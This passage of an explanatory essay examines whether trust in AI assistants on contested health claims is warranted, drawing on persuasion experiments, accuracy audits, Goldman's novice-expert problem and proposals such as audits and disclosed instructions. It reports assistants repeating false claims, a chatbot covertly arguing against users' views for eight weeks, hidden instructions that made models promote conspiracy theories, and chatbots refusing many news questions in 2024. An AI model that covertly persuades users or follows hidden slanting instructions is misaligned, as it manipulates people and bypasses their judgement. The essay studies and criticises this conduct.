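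People were also more cautious about what they would post. The proportion willing to post in support of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard arguments against it, but rose by less than 9 points after they heard arguments for it, whichever model was used.

Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. Increasing people's general trust in AI would therefore make them easier to both inform and mislead, which is why O'Neill objects to trust as a goal in itself. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, perhaps because they had seen it make mistakes.

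### How accurate assistants are on contested claims

If people can't easily tell an accurate assistant from a misleading one, whether their trust is warranted depends heavily on how accurate the public assistants are. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests them on false claims spreading online. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) for January covered eleven assistants, including ChatGPT-5.2, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Overall, they repeated false claims more than 28% of the time.

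The rate of false answers to ordinary questions may differ from 28%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that in an earlier audit NewsGuard used neutral questions, leading questions that assumed a false claim was true, and malicious questions meant to get around safeguards. If, for example, chatbots repeated the claim in reply to 10% of neutral questions, 20% of leading ones and 54% of malicious ones, the average would be 28%. A parent who asks sincerely but assumes that the vaccine is dangerous is asking a leading question, so the relevant rate in this example would be 20%.

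The earlier audit, in August 2025, found an average of 35%, up from 18% a year before. Axios attributes part of the increase to the chatbots' earlier caution, since most of them declined many questions about news and politics in 2024. An assistant that refuses to answer makes few mistakes, but someone who already thinks institutions hide things might take the refusal as confirmation.

Other audits in 2026 give very different impressions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that chatbots including ChatGPT and Gemini did surprisingly well on 30 questions based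 on false stories from China, Iran and Russia, although some AI summaries in search engines called for more caution. The same month, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that multiple models gave misinformation about fake images and false claims for which it had already published fact-checks.

The auditors' results differ partly because they count different things. If an answer makes 20 factual claims and each has a 98% chance of being right, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. An assistant could therefore get nearly every claim right and still fail about a third of the time by Forum AI's measure. Such errors can be trivial, but a suspicious reader who finds one may dismiss the whole answer.

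Accuracy also varies by subject. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) asked seven chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, casually curious questions about nine conspiracy theories. How readily the chatbots pushed back differed markedly from one theory to another. Safeguards seemed strongest on topics where companies risked looking racist and on national traumas such as the 11 September attacks. The answers date from late 2024, so they reveal little about current models, but selective safeguards would give users a reason to trust an assistant on some subjects and not on others.

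Most of these tests concern recent news or conspiracy theories. Vaccines and autism should be an easier subject for an assistant, because researchers have studied the question for decades and their results agree. FitzGerald and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which many of the major chatbots produced disinformation about it, but the researchers had prompted them to do so.

### Open and hidden persuasion

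A company could also try to influence its users by slipping arguments into everyday conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this in a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

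Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, these effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into such a conversation. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) similarly argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world.

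The result suggests that an honest assistant can be open about its aims and still change minds. This agrees with the earlier finding that debunking dialogues still worked when people knew beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them. But the result does not show that openness *helps*, because the open conversation was entirely about the policy, while the hidden arguments came up only when the conversation happened to turn to it. To isolate the effect of disclosure, researchers would have to give people the same conversation with and without a statement of its purpose.

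The parent raises the subject of autism and wants an answer, so they also lack the protection the researchers describe. A small effect does not make hidden persuasion acceptable. The media researcher Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. A user who discovered that an assistant had been secretly trying to change their opinions for eight weeks would be right to trust it less, even if those opinions had barely changed.

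### Relying on institutions the user distrusts

An assistant may not give people who distrust health agencies the second opinion they might hope for. It learned medicine partly from those agencies, and it may look up an agency's website before it answers. If it only repeats what it finds there, it adds nothing to what the agency has already told the public.

The CDC's page on autism shows why this is a problem even for people who trust the agency. *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (National Memo, 2025) reports that the CDC told readers studies had found "no link" between vaccines and autism until November 2025, when a rewrite of the page stunned the agency's own scientists. An assistant that simply followed the CDC would have replaced a sound answer with a misleading one, although the research had not changed. The agency changed the page again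 in July 2026, but *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reports that the page still said the claim that vaccines do not cause autism was not based on evidence.

Official advice on which vaccines to give has been just as unstable. Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal court issued a preliminary injunction against the health department's changes to the childhood vaccine schedule. President Trump later responded to a legal setback with an executive order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children and urged parents and doctors to space them out, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. An assistant that tells the parent what the government recommends should therefore say when the recommendation was made and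 keep the recommendation separate from what the studies found.

Agencies collect data on outbreaks and side effects that few others have, so ignoring them altogether would be a mistake. An assistant can instead look for sources that are unlikely to share the same fault. Suppose three sources each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If two of them copied the third, the chance is still 1 in 10. The Danish vaccine study is valuable to an American parent partly because the US health department could not have altered its results. Asking three assistants the same question gives much less protection, because they were probably trained on many of the same pages.

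Governments can also pressure the companies that build assistants. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models must not favour. The order does not cover assistants sold to the public, and it does not mention vaccines. But a company that wants government contracts may find it simpler to build one model for both the government and the public. Officials also have some say in what counts as neutral.

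A conservative who thinks AI companies lean left may find the order reassuring, while a progressive who distrusts the administration may suspect that companies now shape their answers to please it. Either suspicion could make an assistant less persuasive, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings about bias did. The order also lets companies show they comply by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications and evaluations. If they published those documents, users of every political persuasion could check them.

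### How can a novice judge an expert?

The parent's difficulty is an old one in philosophy. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, given that the novice knows too little to assess the subject directly. Goldman proposed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts offer and their replies to each other
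- whether other experts agree
- what people qualified to judge expertise think of them, including their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their past record

Novices often cannot follow an expert's argument, but Goldman suggested they can notice who answers objections well. A speaker who rebuts every criticism quickly and smoothly probably knows the subject better than one who struggles. AI makes this clue much less useful, because a language model can argue fluently for either side. In Costello's first experiment, people rated the arguments for conspiracy theories stronger than those against them.

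Agreement among experts can be weak evidence, as Goldman showed with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. However many followers there are, their agreement adds no evidence. The philosopher David Coady replied in 2006 that such agreement can still be evidence, and gave a qualified defence of siding with the larger group of experts. A follower may, for example, have chosen the guru for good reasons. An assistant that repeats the CDC resembles a follower, so its agreement is informative only to the extent that it would have objected if the CDC had been wrong.

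Goldman thought past records were the most promising way for novices to judge experts. A novice cannot assess an astronomer's calculations but can see whether a predicted eclipse happens. Similarly, if an assistant warns of a fever or mild rash after the measles vaccine, a parent can see whether one appears. If it does, the parent has some evidence that the assistant knows about vaccines. But this is weak evidence that it is right about autism, which involves different studies and much stronger motives to mislead. The students in Jones and colleagues' study also show how a good record can lead people to accept the next answer even when it is false.

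The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson was more optimistic. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argued that anyone with an ordinary education and internet access can check whether a speaker has relevant training, has a conflict of interest, or keeps repeating refuted claims, and whether most specialists agree. Levy would object that people can fake many of these signs. The CDC's page is an even harder case because a genuine health authority published the misleading statement. A parent who followed Anderson's advice could discover that the page was misleading by comparing it with the conclusions of specialists in other countries, but few parents would think to do so.

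### How an assistant could earn trust

Developers can make trust in an assistant depend more on its accuracy by giving users evidence that would be hard for a misleading assistant to produce. No single method of doing this is sufficient.

**Checkable sources.** A parent who opens a cited study gets some of the feedback that made Jones and colleagues' students more discerning. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who checked sources became better at judging when to rely on an AI, though some still relied on it too much. However, a link that nobody opens can inspire trust whether or not the source supports the answer, like the polished interface in Jacovi and colleagues' example. Only 14 of the 1,000 American AI users in Warren and colleagues' survey always checked its answers. Several people the researchers interviewed had found links to fake or nonexistent pages. Interviewees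 preferred to see the relevant excerpt beside the claim, which is easier to check, but a careful reader should still confirm that the excerpt is genuine.

**Stated uncertainty.** An assistant's confidence is *calibrated* if, for example, 85% of the answers it gives with 85% confidence are correct. Warren and colleagues attached high- or low-confidence labels to both right and wrong answers. People rated answers with a high-confidence label as more accurate (3.77 versus 3.62 on a five-point scale), and the label raised ratings of wrong answers about as much as right ones. Such labels are therefore useful only if they are accurate. Percentages can also confuse people. Some interviewees took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was right or as a sign that the AI had already checked it. A sentence can be clearer than a percentage,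 as in the sound reply, where the assistant admits it can't tell why the nephew stopped talking.

**Admitted errors.** In the same experiment, trust fell by 1.4 points on the five-point scale when people learned that an answer was wrong, but rose by only 0.5 when they learned it was right. Trust fell most when the wrong answer had carried a high-confidence label. Companies that want users to trust them therefore have a motive to keep quiet about mistakes. But warranted trust should fall after a serious mistake. Admitting an error also shows a suspicious user that the assistant will say something it had a reason to avoid saying, which is rare. At present, an assistant usually admits a mistake only when the user points it out. A company could also notify people who had received a seriously wrong medical answer, much as carmakers notify owners of faulty cars.

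**Disclosed instructions.** Costello's experiments show that a few sentences of hidden instructions can make a model promote conspiracy theories instead of correcting them, without users trusting it less. In May 2025 xAI's Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and said it would start publishing them. Publication lets critics search for a slant, which protects even users who never read the instructions. But training also shapes a model's behaviour, and it is much harder to disclose in a form that anyone can assess. Outsiders also need a way to confirm that the published instructions are the ones in use.

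An outside audit that tests thousands of answers reveals far more than one user could learn from a few conversations. It can also detect selective use of true facts if the auditors judge whole answers instead of separate claims. But it is hard to find an auditor whom distrustful people trust. NewsGuard's tests, for instance, are unlikely to reassure many conservatives, since Republican politicians have accused the company of bias against right-wing media. Opponents could design an audit together. A group of vaccine sceptics and a group of pediatricians might write half the questions each, agree beforehand on what evidence would count, and publish every answer. If the sceptics then reported that an assistant had described vaccine studies accurately, a distrustful parent would have better reason to believe them than to believe the company that made the assistant. The two groups would need to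 repeat the audit whenever the company replaced its model, because a good result for the old model is only weak evidence about the new one.
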